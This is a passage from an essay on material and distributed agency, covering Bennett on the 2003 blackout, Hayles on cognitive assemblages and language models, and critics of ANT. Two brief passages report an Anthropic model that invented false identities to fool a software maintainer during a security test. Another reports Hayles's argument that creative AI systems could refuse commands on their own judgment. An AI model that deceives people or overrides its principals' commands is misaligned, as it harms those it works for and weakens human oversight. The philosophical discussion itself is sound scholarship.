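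The sequence began in the northern Ohio territory of the utility FirstEnergy. At 13:31 a generating unit at Eastlake, near Cleveland, shut itself down as its operator tried to get more reactive power out of it. Shortly after 14:14 the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. The server that ran it failed at 14:41 and the backup at 14:54. Automatic pages alerted the company's computer staff, who restarted the server but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again. For over an hour nobody in the control room realised that the alarms had stopped. After 15:05, three of the company's main transmission lines failed because they touched trees it had let grow too tall. Other organisations phoned to report trouble, but the operators discounted the reports because their own outdated information did not show it.

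The regional coordinator, which monitored FirstEnergy's system, could not see the danger either. One of its analysts had switched off an automatic routine to fix an error, forgotten to switch it back on and gone to lunch. By 15:46 the only remedy left was to cut at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. Nobody did this, and it may already have been too late. Smaller lines failed in turn, and at 16:06 the loss of one more large line started the uncontrollable cascade.

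These findings bear out Bennett's point that no single person or thing produced the blackout. She could have made more of the alarms, which are missing from her list of main participants. FirstEnergy had delegated, in Latour's sense, the job of watching for problems to a program, without which the operators would have had to scan many displays by hand. But the program affected events by stopping, so Bennett's vocabulary of striving and lively matter suits it less well than it suits the trees, which grew into the wires.

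The Task Force disagreed with Bennett's account of reactive power. It accepted that the Cleveland–Akron area had very little to spare, since its generators held about 688 megavars in reserve, barely more than the 660 that one nuclear plant there could supply. But it found that the shortage "was not a cause in itself". It blamed FirstEnergy for failing to study its system's weaknesses, notice the system deteriorating and trim its trees, and it blamed regional organisations for poor support. It also concluded that long-distance power transfers did not cause or contribute to the blackout, since flows passing through the area accounted for only 10 per cent of the load on its lines. The link Bennett draws from deregulation through trade to the shortage therefore lacks support for that day. The political fault the investigators did find was that the industry body that wrote the reliability standards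 had no authority to enforce them.

The electricity did not choose its path either. Current divides among the available paths according to physical laws, and grid managers use software to calculate where a shipment will actually go. The investigators' model of the system just before the first of the three lines failed came within 4 per cent of the measured flow on each of five key lines. The loop around Lake Erie happened later, during the cascade, and nobody had planned it. It surprised people, which is enough to support Bennett's claim that electricity made an unplanned difference, but saying that the electricity "chooses" its path adds nothing to the explanation.

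### Trajectory in place of a goal

Bennett finds the ideas of efficacy, trajectory and causality mixed together in the word "agency". Efficacy is the capacity to make something new happen. Philosophers often trace this capacity to someone's plan. Bennett does not deny that people have intentions, but compares an intention to a pebble thrown into a pond, whose ripples merge with others and do not determine the outcome alone.

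Bennett therefore doubts that many events can be explained by one thing pushing the next, like billiard balls, because effects act back on their causes. In the blackout, each line that failed put more load on the rest. She borrows Hannah Arendt's distinction between a cause, which determines an event, and the event's origins, which are elements that can be recognised only after the event has brought them together. Arendt thought that intentions brought the elements together, but Bennett replies that anything might, even a sound or a shoe.

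Trajectory is a direction of movement away from somewhere, even if the destination is obscure or absent. Moral philosophers have usually understood this direction as purpose and linked it to a mind that can choose. Bennett replaces purpose with Jacques Derrida's idea of messianicity, an open-ended promise of something to come that is never fulfilled. She can then say that an assemblage has a drive without saying that it intends anything.

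Replacing purpose with trajectory seems sensible for garbage and storms. It matters more for machines that work towards results, because a trajectory sets no standard for success or failure and need not involve the adaptation that makes a system goal-directed. The current around Lake Erie had a direction, but no outcome would have counted as a failure for it. On Bennett's view, then, an AI agent is one more member of many assemblages, and its arrival would not require her to revise her theory. For the same reason, evidence that AI agents do or do not have goals would neither support nor undermine the theory. Anyone who wants to know whether a system will look for another route when the first is blocked needs the concept of purpose, which she has set aside.

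Bennett defends treating the differences as unimportant by arguing that nobody really knows how human agency works, so nobody can be sure that nonhuman processes differ from it in kind. But for the same reason, nobody can be sure that they are the same in kind. We can also often observe that a thing adjusts its behaviour to reach an outcome, even when we don't know how it does so. Bennett grants that humans can form intentions and reflect on what they have done, but adds, following the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, that this capacity may itself have come from tools, since a stone axe reminded its owner of a past need. So she recognises that different bodies have different powers, but she gives no test for sorting them.

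### The walls of the two houses

Bennett's approach does bring out something in the heating example that the comparison between the two devices hides. The saving on the bill comes from the schedule, the tariff and the walls together, and "assemblage" describes that combination well. The planner could heat early only because the house held enough warmth to last from 17:00 to 20:00. In a house that lost a full degree an hour, heating to 21 °C by 17:00 would keep it warm enough only until 19:00, and the planner would have to buy power at the high rate after all.

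The description is less helpful in telling the members apart. Both houses have the same trajectory while they cool in the early evening, which gives no reason to expect that only the thermostat is about to switch the heating on. The planner would also respond to a new tariff, whereas the walls would go on losing heat exactly as before, yet "trajectory" covers both.

Spinoza's striving differs from a planner's goal, though the two might seem similar because a complex body compensates for disturbances. The striving is to persist, whereas a planner's goal can be anything. For example, the tenant could reset the range to between 15 and 17 °C tonight, and the device would last just as long.

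### Responsibility when agency is shared

Bennett accepts that distributive agency weakens blame. She thinks autonomy in the strong sense does not exist, so no individual can bear full responsibility for the effects of an action. She was therefore reluctant to blame the energy traders in the most punitive way, even though she noticed that FirstEnergy's directors were all too eager to conclude that no one was at fault. She wants people to search more widely for the sources of harm, in selfish intentions and energy policy but also in housing pressure, high consumption and unstable currents. She writes that she would enjoy naming deregulation and corporate greed as the real culprits, but she will say only that corporations are one place where reform can start.

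For Bennett, individuals remain responsible for how they respond to the assemblages they belong to. They can try to leave a harmful one or join one that tends towards better ends. She compares a person inside an assemblage to someone riding a bicycle on a gravel road, who can lean one way or the other but does not alone decide where the bicycle goes.

The Task Force's account of the same blackout shows that causes can be spread widely without weakening blame. It named failings at the utility, its reliability council and the regional coordinators, and still concluded that the blackout was preventable. It found that FirstEnergy did not return its system to a safe state within thirty minutes of losing the first line and did not warn its neighbours of the emergency. The industry's rules assume that equipment will fail at unpredictable times and require operators to be ready for it. The company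 therefore had a duty to handle the surprises of matter that Bennett treats as a reason to hesitate over blame. A list of actants does not include such duties or show what was foreseeable.

Bennett thinks democratic politics sometimes needs outrage, for example over the torture of prisoners in Iraq. She ends by calling it a political judgment whether to stress shared agency in order to resist a politics of blame, or to understate the agency of things in order to hold particular people accountable.

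### Objections from Lemke and Lettow

In a 2018 critique, the sociologist Thomas Lemke argues that Bennett's two main ideas conflict, because thing-power is a force that things possess before they enter into any relation, while the agency of an assemblage depends on relations. Bennett's text supports this, since she says both that an actant never acts alone and that an assemblage gets its capacity to act from the vitality of its materials. Lemke adds that a force present in everything flattens the differences between things that stand in hierarchies. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Oslo, he called for a relational account of agency that would allow a more materialist view of politics. On his reading, Bennett replaces politics with appeals to become more sensitive and consume differently.

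In *Turning the turn*, Lettow (2017) objects to new materialism generally and argues that historical materialists, who follow Marx's theory of history, have already debated some of its problems. She distinguishes materialisms that make claims about what matter is from those that start with human practice, and she wants critical theory to give up any turn to matter itself. For the grid, this would mean starting with the people who own, run and regulate it. The media scholar Cubitt (2010) made a similar point on his blog about Nigeria's state power company, which by 2005 could no longer sustain the purchases required by its contract with Enron. He agreed with Bennett that such networks can collapse suddenly, but held that nobody can understand the collapse apart from the political economy of capital.

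Bennett can reply that she explicitly recognises unequal power within an assemblage. She also calls exposing hidden human interests indispensable for holding officials to account, and doubts only that it is enough, because revelations of greed often fail to move anyone. When critics complained that theorists like her had retreated from economic justice into questions of mood, she answered that no government will redistribute wealth unless people are disposed to accept it. *Why the turn to matter matters* (2024) defends new materialism against post-Marxist critics, arguing that they have mischaracterised it and that it can help to re-examine critique and responsibility without rejecting them.

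These replies answer the charge that Bennett has no room for corporations. They answer less well the charge that she blurs kinds of agency, because unequal power is only a difference in amount. In Cubitt's example, the contract bound the power company to buy, which is a different kind of influence from the resistance of a wire, even if both contributed to a power cut. Defenders of asymmetry make the broader charge that describing agency this way hides human power.

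### A language model as a material thing

Puzio (2025) applies these ideas to language models in *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model*. She criticises the debate over their agency for focusing on the properties of individuals and taking humans as the standard, and proposes a relational approach that draws on both ANT and new materialism. Because people often think of language models as immaterial, she distinguishes several ways in which they are material: what it takes to produce them, how they appear in devices, and what they do to users and their bodies. She argues that examining these reveals a hidden network of human workers, large technology companies, and environmental and technological nonhumans.

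Puzio describes agency as coming from relations in a network, and the proposal does not require matter to have a vitality of its own, though the title might suggest thing-power. This is closer to ANT, and to the relational account Lemke asked for, than to Bennett's storm drain example. The proposal also draws attention to workers and companies, which partly answers the worry that a focus on matter leads people to overlook power. It does not settle whether a model pursues goals, since it moves the discussion away from what a model is like in itself.

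## Katherine Hayles's cognitive assemblages: a line between things that interpret and things that do not

Like Bennett, N. Katherine Hayles blames the belief in human superiority for much of the ecological crisis and holds that people act as members of larger groupings that include other species and machines. Unlike Bennett, she divides these members by whether they interpret information, arguing that living things and many computers do and that rocks and glaciers do not. This distinction is central to *Unthought* (2017), her book about how much human and machine activity goes on without consciousness.

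### Cognition without consciousness

Hayles limits the word "thinking" to sustained conscious work with symbols, such as proving a theorem or writing a poem. She defines cognition much more broadly, as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning" (quoted in a review in Electronic Book Review). The definition does not mention awareness, and Hayles thinks most human cognition happens without it. For instance, people avoid stepping on a snake before they consciously notice it.

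She calls this faster capacity nonconscious cognition. In *When We Became Posthuman*, an interview with Damiani (2025), she distinguished it from Freud's unconscious, which consists of material that consciousness has walled off. Nonconscious cognition is older than consciousness and keeps supplying it with information about the body and its surroundings, most of which consciousness ignores. In her three-layer picture, conscious thought is slow and can attend to little at once, nonconscious cognition lies beneath it, and both depend on material processes that do not interpret anything.

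In *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Hayles adds a layer between conscious thought and nonconscious cognition. She calls it implicit cognition, and it controls learned movements such as riding a bicycle. She cites an experiment in which Scott Albert, John Krakauer and colleagues rotated the path of a cursor by 20, 40 or 60 degrees and asked people to steer it to a dot with a joystick. Implicit learning reached the same steady state whatever the rotation, while conscious learning took longer when the rotation was larger. This is good evidence that people have two ways of learning, only one of them conscious. Whether a tree or a computer has any cognition depends instead on how Hayles applies her definition.

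### Where the line runs

For Hayles, interpreting involves choosing. A choice can be one of the "programmatic decisions among alternative courses of action" and need not involve free will. Her example is a tree that is genetically programmed to move its leaves to catch more sun. A glacier, however, cannot choose a shady valley over a sunny plain. She therefore classes humans, all other living things and many technical systems as cognizers, and material processes and inanimate objects as noncognizers.

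Her terms for the sources of action follow this division. *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages* (Hayles, 2018) distinguishes "human and technical actors" from "material forces", which cognizers "direct, use, and interpret". Latour would call both actants. Hayles therefore rejects a flat account of agency, which uses a single sense of "acting" for everything that has effects, though she does not deny that noncognizers have effects.

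Hayles defended the division against Tony Sampson, who works in affect theory and is closer to Bennett, in the dialogue *Unthought Meets the Assemblage Brain* (Hayles and Sampson, 2018). Sampson wanted to include noncognizers on more equal terms. He suggested that a storm makes a kind of nonintentional decision when it changes direction because human technologies have affected the sea's temperature. Hayles replied that rocks do not make choices, and that what nonliving things do can be explained by all the forces on them. Engineers can model even very erratic physical events this way. The 2003 blackout supports her view, since physical laws were enough to explain the electricity's path.

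Hayles at first welcomed new materialism as a "burst of oxygen to a fatigued brain", but she came to think that it leaves out cognition. She also faults a passage by the philosopher Elizabeth Grosz for relying on "force" without separating the kinds of force that scientists have long distinguished. Sampson answered that new materialists do include conscious thought, but as something weak that comes after feelings and bodily responses. He may be right about consciousness, but his answer does not address another of Hayles's complaints. She wants terms that apply to both people and computers, and she could find nothing in a computer that corresponds to "drives" and "intensities", at least nothing a computer scientist would recognise.

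Her argument about rocks has its own difficulty. Every step a computer takes also results from physical forces, in its circuits, so engineers could in principle explain a traffic computer the way they explain a landslide. Hayles needs a reason to say that the computer chooses and the landslide does not. She finds it in the if/else command, which makes a program do one thing if certain conditions hold and another if they do not. She takes from the philosopher John Dewey the idea that the meaning of an action lies in its consequences. A program that selects an action anticipates a consequence, she argues, and so makes meaning for itself.

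She goes on to credit computers with intentions. Her example is the dictation program Dragon Dictate, which asks users to correct its mistakes and gradually adjusts to their pronunciation and vocabulary. Its intention, she says, is to arrive at an accurate text. Earlier in the dialogue she was more careful. She wrote that computers operate to fulfil their purposes, then replaced "purposes" with "design mandates" because the first word assumes that a computer knows it has a purpose. An intention in her sense is thus something a designer can put into a machine without making it aware.

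### Who decides in Los Angeles traffic

Hayles uses "cognitive assemblage" to mean an arrangement of human and technical cognizers through which information, interpretations and meanings circulate. Its members can change, and the cognizers make it flexible. Her starting threshold is low. According to its abstract, *Cognitive Assemblages* (Hayles, 2016) starts from processes that use information to make choices within contexts.

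One of Hayles's examples, which she described to the AI research company Emerj, is the Automated Traffic Surveillance and Control system in Los Angeles. Drivers join and leave it all day, and the central system communicates continuously with whoever is on the streets. *Blocking All Lanes*, in the magazine Cabinet, describes the city's traffic management as among the earliest and most extensive anywhere, and LA Weekly put the region's traffic at 30 million vehicle trips a day.

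According to LA Weekly, when a car passes over a wire loop in the asphalt, the loop sends a click to a centre in the basement of City Hall. Cameras also send live video to computers, which according to Cabinet (2005) monitor and control the speed and flow of traffic autonomously. A single click shows only that a vehicle has passed. The computers interpret it by combining it with many others, so the same click can indicate a free-flowing street or a growing queue. This is what Hayles means by a context that connects information with meaning.

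The computers then decide how to control the signals, and the drivers interpret the signals. A driver may brake, hurry through on amber or turn into a side street, where the loops will register her. Neither the computers nor the drivers alone determine how the traffic moves. The asphalt, the electricity and the momentum of the cars also affect what happens, but they do not interpret anything. If a car skids through a red light on a wet road, the water has affected the traffic without deciding anything.

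A loop by itself would also be a noncognizer, because it responds to every car in the same way. Early automatic signals had a similar limitation. Cabinet reports that when cities introduced them, defenders of the traffic police insisted that an officer could weave cars through oncoming traffic in a way no mechanical device could. This was a fair objection to signals on a fixed timer. Latour would describe both a timer and a responsive computer as devices to which the city has delegated a policeman's task. Hayles adds that only the computer uses information about the street to choose what to do.

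Hayles points out that most people notice little of such arrangements. At a busy airport, controllers, pilots and computers exchange information at high speed, but a passenger sees the runway appear and perhaps hears an announcement. In high-frequency trading, programs buy and sell financial assets faster than any person can, so even the people in charge briefly see as little as the passenger does. She writes that the programs draw inferences, analyse contexts and make decisions in milliseconds, within what she calls a space of "punctuated agency". They also react to one another, which she compares to the behaviour of a swarm.

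Hayles doubts that regulation could solve the problems this causes, because finance has become so dependent on the programs. The reviewer in Electronic Book Review found her unnecessarily pessimistic, and pointed out that Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton had both proposed taxes in 2016 that would have reduced such trading. The reviewer seems right, because although the programs are too fast for people to intervene during a trade, legislators can still change in advance what makes a trade profitable.

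### Five criteria for cognition

*Bacteria to AI* (2025) extends the theory into what Hayles calls the integrated cognitive framework. According to the book's abstract, the framework covers humans, nonhuman lifeforms and "some computational media, including artificial intelligence". Hayles holds that all living things, down to bacteria, have cognitive capabilities. For each, she asks about its umwelt, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular creature's senses and capacities present it.

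In her essay on cognitive modes, Hayles sets out five criteria that an organism's behaviour must meet to count as cognitive: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning (SIRAL). Interpreting requires selecting among options, so an interpretation can be wrong. Learning means changing behaviour because of earlier experience. She wants the criteria to separate cognition from adaptation, by which she means an inflexible, automatic response.

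Hayles uses Eduard Pflüger's 1853 frog experiments as a negative case. Pflüger removed the brains of several frogs and put acid-soaked paper on their bellies. Each frog still tried to wipe the acid away with one leg, and if Pflüger cut that leg off, it made the same movement with the other. Hayles grants that the frogs sensed the acid, interpreted the information and responded. But the response was automatic, and they did not anticipate or learn. She contrasts them with tree-frog embryos that Karen Warkentin studied in Costa Rica. These embryos hatched early when a snake attacked, some from eggs already in its mouth, even though hatching looks like a fixed biological process.

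The evidence that every living thing meets all five criteria is weaker. Yitzhak Pilpel's team fed bacteria two sugars, lactose and then maltose. After several generations, the bacteria activated their genes for digesting maltose as soon as they met lactose. Hayles classes this as an adaptation because it works through genetics, though she thinks it blurs the boundary. Monica Gagliano's team reported that young pea plants learned to associate the breeze from a fan with light and grew towards the fan. Another researcher could not reproduce the result, which Gagliano's team attributed to different lighting. Since Hayles makes learning a requirement, her claim that all life is cognitive depends partly on disputed experiments like this one.

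The thermostat is easy to classify, because Hayles explicitly excludes devices that work solely through automatic feedback. It follows a fixed rule, so it cannot anticipate, and its behavior does not change with experience.

The planner does much better. It selects one schedule from many, and it can choose badly if its model of the house is wrong. It responds flexibly to a new tariff, and its preheating is a form of anticipation. But it does not learn. Suppose the tenant seals her draughty windows, so that the house loses only a third of a degree an hour with the heating off. If the planner plans the whole evening at 16:00 from the old estimate, it will buy two hours of heating when one would be enough. The house will be at about 21.7 °C by 21:00, well above the limit, and the planner will make the same mistake the next evening.

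Strictly applied, then, the criteria class both the planner and the thermostat as noncognizers. Adding a short routine that compared the planner's forecasts with the thermometer and corrected its estimate would make the planner a cognizer. This seems an odd place to draw the line, since the most important difference between the two devices is that the planner looks ahead, which it does even without the routine. The criteria are more informative when applied one at a time than as a single pass-or-fail test. Computer scientists have devised graded tests for some of the same abilities.

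Hayles has also moved the line. In 2018 she treated the if/else command as the basis of meaning in computers, and wrote that cognition ranges upwards from a minimal level in simple programs. A thermostat's rule is easy to write with if/else, so a digital thermostat could fairly have been called a minimal cognizer. Critics who found that threshold too low now have less to object to, but the change also puts some of her earlier examples in doubt. A tree that moves its leaves as its genes dictate would now need to show some flexibility beyond its genetic program. Hayles says that there is no "right" set of criteria and that a set should be judged by its usefulness. She also treats cognition as a spectrum, on which plants are minimally cognitive and humans very sophisticated, so calling something a cognizer does not imply that it resembles a person.

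### Language models without a body

Hayles argues that large language models meet the criteria if the first, sensing, is modified. They cannot sense their physical surroundings, the server farms, but they do sense a "conceptual" environment, made up of the representations they have built from the human writing in their training data. They interpret it through networks of correlations between words, and their responses vary with the context. They can anticipate how a person is likely to react to being deceived or criticised. They have also learned, since they acquired language through training.

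But she also lists many limitations. The models have no bodily experience, emotions, desires or preferences. They have a model of language but not of the world, so they make mistakes about things like the weight of a stack of coins, and they may invent legal references. Hayles calls this a "systemic fragility of reference". She told Damiani that human language depends on breathing and on shaping words with the mouth, which connects words with feeling, and that a language model has no experience of either. She therefore doubts whether critics can read its texts as they read human ones, assuming that the writer chose each word for a specific reason.

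Parts of this account already need revising, as Hayles expected. She said in the interview that some of her book was obsolete because researchers had since found that many models rely on heuristics, quick rules that work well enough. The tests she cites for the models' abilities are also open to doubt. She reports, for example, that GPT-4 solved ten of ten coding problems from before 2021 and none of ten later ones, which suggests it had copied the earlier answers from its training data.

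Her description also fits AI agents less closely than the chatbots she was writing about. She notes that a model remembers nothing once a session ends, but the harness can give an agent a memory. The tenant's agent can request a thermometer reading, so its environment includes the temperature of an actual house, even if the reading reaches the model as text. But the harness does not give the agent a body that can be cold.

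Her remark that language models lack desires seems to conflict with what she has said about simpler programs. In 2018 she discussed *Taroko Gorge*, a short program by the poet Nick Montfort that composes endless lines about a landscape by picking words at random from lists. She said that the computer running it has beliefs, desires and intentions, and described its desires as "fulfilling the functions specified by the program". In that sense a language model has desires too, so she must mean something closer to feeling when she says it lacks them. Neither sense helps the tenant much, who wants to know whether her agent will keep trying to cut the bill after the landlord ignores its letter. An agent might persist without feeling anything, and the poetry program fulfils its functions without facing any obstacle.

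### Meaning or formal computation

Many philosophers would object that Hayles finds meaning where there is only symbol manipulation. Their best-known argument is John Searle's Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rule book to answer questions in Chinese. His answers may be good, but he understands none of them, and Searle argued that a computer is in the same position.

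Hayles replies that Searle's example misleads because it puts a person, who is capable of much more, into the role of a simple component. She describes what the computer running *Taroko Gorge* "knows", including how to sort words into grammatical categories, how to select them and how fast to scroll them. But she concedes that it does not understand what the words mean, which is what Searle was asking about.

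The poet and programmer John Cayley, whose work Hayles has analysed, re-examines her argument in *Literary Texts as Cognitive Codependents*. He objects that whatever Montfort's program "knows" is what Montfort and other programmers designed into it. He argues that text inside the machine consists of formal representations whose significance lies entirely in their structure, and that it becomes language only when someone reads it. He calls the relation between writers and computers codependency because a writer relies on the program and adapts to it without sharing any meaning with it. He applies the same reasoning to language models.

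The objection is persuasive about *Taroko Gorge* but less so about a language model, because nobody wrote down the relations between words that the model acquires in training. Hayles makes this point against Emily Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots" and held that readers project all the meaning onto the models' texts. Hayles says that words also get meaning from other words, since otherwise there would be no dictionaries, and that the patterns among words carry a great deal about human life. The comparison is limited, because a dictionary is useful only to people who already know what some of its words refer to.

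She has also answered biologists who hold that only living things make meaning. In *Can computers create meaning* (2021), she complains that Terrence Deacon and other biosemioticians, who study signs in living things, often know a lot about biology but little about how computers work. That would not make Deacon wrong, but it would be a reason to check his claims about computers.

Part of the disagreement comes from two uses of "meaning". On the view Hayles takes from Dewey, the planner's forecast of 21 °C has meaning for the planner because a different forecast would lead it to a different schedule. Cayley asks whether a text means anything to whatever produced it, as a poem about a gorge does to someone who has been there. Dewey's sense is enough to explain why the planner switches the heating on at 16:00, but not to establish that the planner understands warmth. Much of the resistance to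 Hayles comes from her using one word for both senses.

### Symbiosis and conflicting goals

Hayles describes humans and computers as symbionts, partners whose lives depend on each other. She estimates that if all the computational media in the United States suddenly stopped working, millions of people would die before anyone could restore order. That is a reason to take the relationship seriously, but it shows only that people depend on the machines, not that the two have compatible goals.

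Partners in a biological symbiosis can also harm one another, as in one of Hayles's own examples. When Anna Karenina throws herself in front of a train, the microbes in her body die with her. Hayles uses the case to show that people sometimes act as individuals, but Anna's act is also disastrous for her microbial partners. Hayles's account of machine intentions makes such conflicts hard to describe, because she mostly derives the intentions from what the designers wanted. That approach does not fit the Anthropic model that created false identities during a security test, since by Fourie's account nobody had programmed the goals behind its behaviour.

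Hayles told Damiani that the growing interaction between humans, technology and other species brings "existential risks" as well as opportunities. C21's *N Katherine Hayles*, a report of one of her lectures, says she offered a choice between becoming more dependent on machines that can adapt and decide, and continually questioning that dependence. She thought drone swarms and similar technologies needed scrutiny, though self-regulating systems had also greatly improved people's lives.

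Hayles's proposals for artificial intelligence are in tension. In a review of *Bacteria to AI*, Larsen (2026) reports her argument that creative systems would need looser controls, so that they could refuse commands based on their own judgment of whether a problem is interesting. She also says that regulation must protect human safety and rights, and she discusses the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. Larsen quotes her hope that humans will become guardians responsible for the welfare of "all cognitive beings, biological as well as technical". A guardian needs to know when to overrule a system that refuses a command, and cannot decide this from whether the system counts as a cognizer.

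Hayles's way of analysing an assemblage is more useful here than the idea of symbiosis. Someone worried about a trading program or a drone can ask which members sense, which interpret and which decide, and how much time a person has to step in. These questions would lead the tenant to the moment between her agent drafting the letter and sending it, when she could require the software to wait for her approval.

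## The case for asymmetry: only some things act

Hayles counts many computers, like people, among the things that act. Other critics of ANT and of Bennett have grouped all machines with rocks, as things that don't act. They accept that machines and materials affect what happens, but deny that having an effect is enough to count as acting. They disagree about what else is required, and those disagreements matter now that some machines can plan.

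### Who speaks for the scallops

*Epistemological chicken* (Collins and Yearley, 1992) is named after the game in which people run across a road in front of traffic and the last to cross wins. Collins and Yearley thought that each new school in the sociology of science had shown its nerve by giving up one more ordinary certainty, and that ANT had given up the distinction between people and things. They argued that ANT's move looked radical but was a retreat.

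Their argument depends on how sociologists had learned to study science. Harry Collins had followed a dispute in the 1970s over whether the American physicist Joseph Weber had detected gravitational waves. Physicists could tell whether a detector worked only by seeing whether it picked up waves, but they needed a working detector to know whether there were any waves to pick up. Observations alone could not settle the dispute, so Collins studied how the physicists' dealings with one another settled it. He turned this approach into a rule of method, quoted in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, that sociologists should treat nature "as though it did not affect our perception of it". The rule lets sociologists explain what scientists believe without first accepting what scientists say about nature.

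Callon's study of scallops breaks the rule of symmetry. It explains the project's collapse partly by the larvae's failure to anchor, so somebody has to know that they failed to anchor. A sociologist can find out by doing marine biology, at which he has no special skill, or by repeating what marine biologists report. Latour's door-closer raises the same difficulty, because an engineer can explain a hinge and a piston better than Latour can. Collins and Yearley concluded that treating people and things symmetrically returns authority to the scientists and engineers whose claims sociologists had learned to examine from a distance.

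Latour and Callon (1992), in *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, replied to Collins and Yearley in the same volume (Collins taught at the University of Bath). They understood the charge against them as a return to naturalism and technical determinism, the beliefs that nature dictates science and machines dictate society. In their view, Collins and Yearley could imagine only two sources of explanation, so they assumed that anyone who stopped explaining things through society must be explaining them through nature. Latour and Callon wanted to explain how people come to divide the world into nature and society. They also refused to start from a division between intentional action and mere behaviour. People constantly grant intentions to things and take them away again, as when a coroner decides whether a death was an accident. Latour and Callon thought sociologists should study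 how people do this instead of deciding in advance which things have intentions.

The reply is right that Callon described how the marine researchers gained and then lost the right to speak for the larvae, and did not simply borrow their authority. But his account also depends on some larvae having attached to some collectors, and for that he relied on the researchers' counts. Collins and Yearley's alternative has its own weakness, since it treats nature as if it had no influence while taking reputations and interests as given. The essay that quotes Collins's rule suggests that "sociological foundationalist" would describe him better than his own label, "empirical relativist".

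Their worry about authority matters more in practice now than it did in 1992. A government institute told the public about the model that invented identities to fool a software maintainer. Anyone who writes that the model tried to deceive someone is repeating an expert's interpretation of a log, much as Callon repeated an expert's count of larvae.

### Goals that refer to the future

Andrew Pickering, who edited the volume in which the exchange appeared, looked for a position between the two sides in a 1993 article and a 1995 book, both called *The Mangle of Practice*. He agreed with ANT that the material world does things and is not just something people interpret. Storms and floods are examples, and scientists build machines to capture and direct such powers. Nobody knows beforehand what a new machine will do, so the scientist sets it up, steps back to watch, meets some resistance, and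 then changes either the machine or the aim.

Pickering's main case is the physicist Donald Glaser, who invented the bubble chamber in the 1950s. In this device, charged particles leave trails of bubbles in a superheated liquid. Glaser hoped to use it to study cosmic rays so that he could avoid the big teams forming around particle accelerators. Cosmic rays arrive at unpredictable moments, so he tried to make a passing particle trigger the chamber. The chamber could not respond fast enough, and Glaser eventually took it to an accelerator. The liquid's behaviour had changed his goal, as Latour's professor said tools do.

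But Pickering would not extend symmetry to goals. Humans set goals that refer to future states and then try to bring those states about, and he saw no reason to think that quarks, microbes or machine tools do the same. People model their goals on what their culture already contains and revise them when the world resists, as Glaser did. Still, unlike the chamber, Glaser had goals and could be disappointed when he didn't meet them.

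This distinguishes people from things more exactly than Latour did, and it supplies the standard of success that Bennett's trajectory lacks. But the criterion requires neither flesh nor consciousness, and even in 1993 it did not obviously exclude every machine. In 1971 the computer scientists Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published STRIPS, a program that took a description of a desired state, such as a box in a certain room, and searched for a sequence of robot actions that would produce it.

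### Consequences without agency

The anthropologist Alf Hornborg objects to ANT mainly for political reasons. In 2015, in *The political economy of technofetishism*, he still wrote of "the agency of modern artifacts", provided that people understood it as dependent on human subjectivity. He compared modern technology with the animism of native Amazonia, where people may credit artifacts with personhood and intentions. An outside observer readily concludes that these artifacts have their powers only because people believe in them. Hornborg argued that modern machines also depend on belief, although modern people think their machines are different. A machine runs only as long as exchange rates and financial strategies keep it supplied, and these depend on what people believe. Two years later, in *Artifacts have consequences, not agency*, he stopped attributing agency to artifacts but kept the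 point about dependence.

Hornborg (2021) makes the later case most fully in *Los objetos no tienen deseos*, the Spanish translation of an article in *American Anthropologist*. He applies Marx's term "fetishism" to treating nonliving things as if they had the properties of living ones. He argues that an industrial machine can exist only where labour, land, materials and energy flow in from elsewhere, often from poorer places. Market prices make these exchanges look even because they reflect what people will pay, not how much land or labour went into the goods. The machine then looks like a product of pure ingenuity that works by its own power. Hornborg thinks that writers who credit artifacts with agency strengthen this illusion, since they study local groupings of people and things and overlook world trade. He accepts that money has causal power, and complains that the same writers mostly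 ignore it.

Hornborg draws his line between subjects and objects, not between humans and everything else. He argues that Latour treats the distinctions between subject and object, society and nature, and human and nonhuman as one. They differ because nature contains many creatures that feel, and society is full of objects. Gregory Bateson, an anthropologist who wrote on communication, had pointed out that a kicked stone and a kicked dog respond differently, because the dog moves by its own energy. For Hornborg, the important difference is that the dog can also choose its response. He adds a second distinction, between processes that involve symbols and those that do not, to mark what is special about people. These distinctions, he says, separate aspects that may be thoroughly mixed in one event. Climate change, for example, involves both the carbon cycle and capitalism, but that is no reason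 to study both with the same concepts.

Hornborg's use of Latour's book on Aramis, an automated transit system for Paris that never came into service, is less convincing. The book's cover attributes desires to technological innovation, especially "a desire to be born", and Hornborg asks what this could be except anthropomorphism. It certainly is anthropomorphism, but it is a joke, like Latour's description of a door-closer as being on strike. Anyone who reads ANT as a method, as Sayes does, can ignore such jokes without losing any of the method.

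Hornborg also attacks Bennett's account of the 2003 blackout, which he thinks makes the grid partly responsible. He compares this with the medieval trials of insects that had ruined crops. The comparison is unfair to Bennett, who hesitated to blame anyone. It also creates a problem for Hornborg, because insects are alive and so, on his view, can act. The trials were absurd because an insect cannot understand or answer a charge. So a thing may be able to act without being answerable for what it does, and a theory can give machines some agency without excusing the people who run them.

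Andreas Malm, a human ecologist at Hornborg's university, applies a similar argument to global warming in *The Progress of This Storm* (2018). Coal and carbon dioxide have enormous effects, but on his view they do not act, because they intend nothing. The people who dig up coal and burn it for a reason do act. In earlier historical work, Malm argued that British cotton manufacturers switched from water to steam in the nineteenth century, although water power was still cheaper, because steam let them build mills in towns, where workers were plentiful and easier to discipline.

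His case holds even though the manufacturers did not mean to warm the planet, as Davidson's example of the alerted burglar shows. They intentionally burned coal, and by doing so they helped to warm the planet. The coal did nothing on purpose under any description. The ordinary view of action can therefore account for unintended harm, although Bennett treats such harm as a reason to look beyond intentions.

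In *Agency between humanism and posthumanism*, the anthropologist Kipnis examines the charge, made against Latour in two earlier articles, that talk of nonhuman agency hides who profits. Kipnis is himself critical of Latour, but he concludes that the habits of people who use ANT, not its theory of agency, hold back critical studies of capitalism. The cases discussed so far mostly support him. Latour noticed which visitors the door-closer shut out, and an ANT description of the heating planner leads to the electricity company's reasons for its tariff. Hornborg's complaint is stronger when a description only lists the participants. A complete list of the coal, the steam engine, the workers and the mill owners may still leave out that the owners chose steam to control the workers.

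### Actions that a machine can copy

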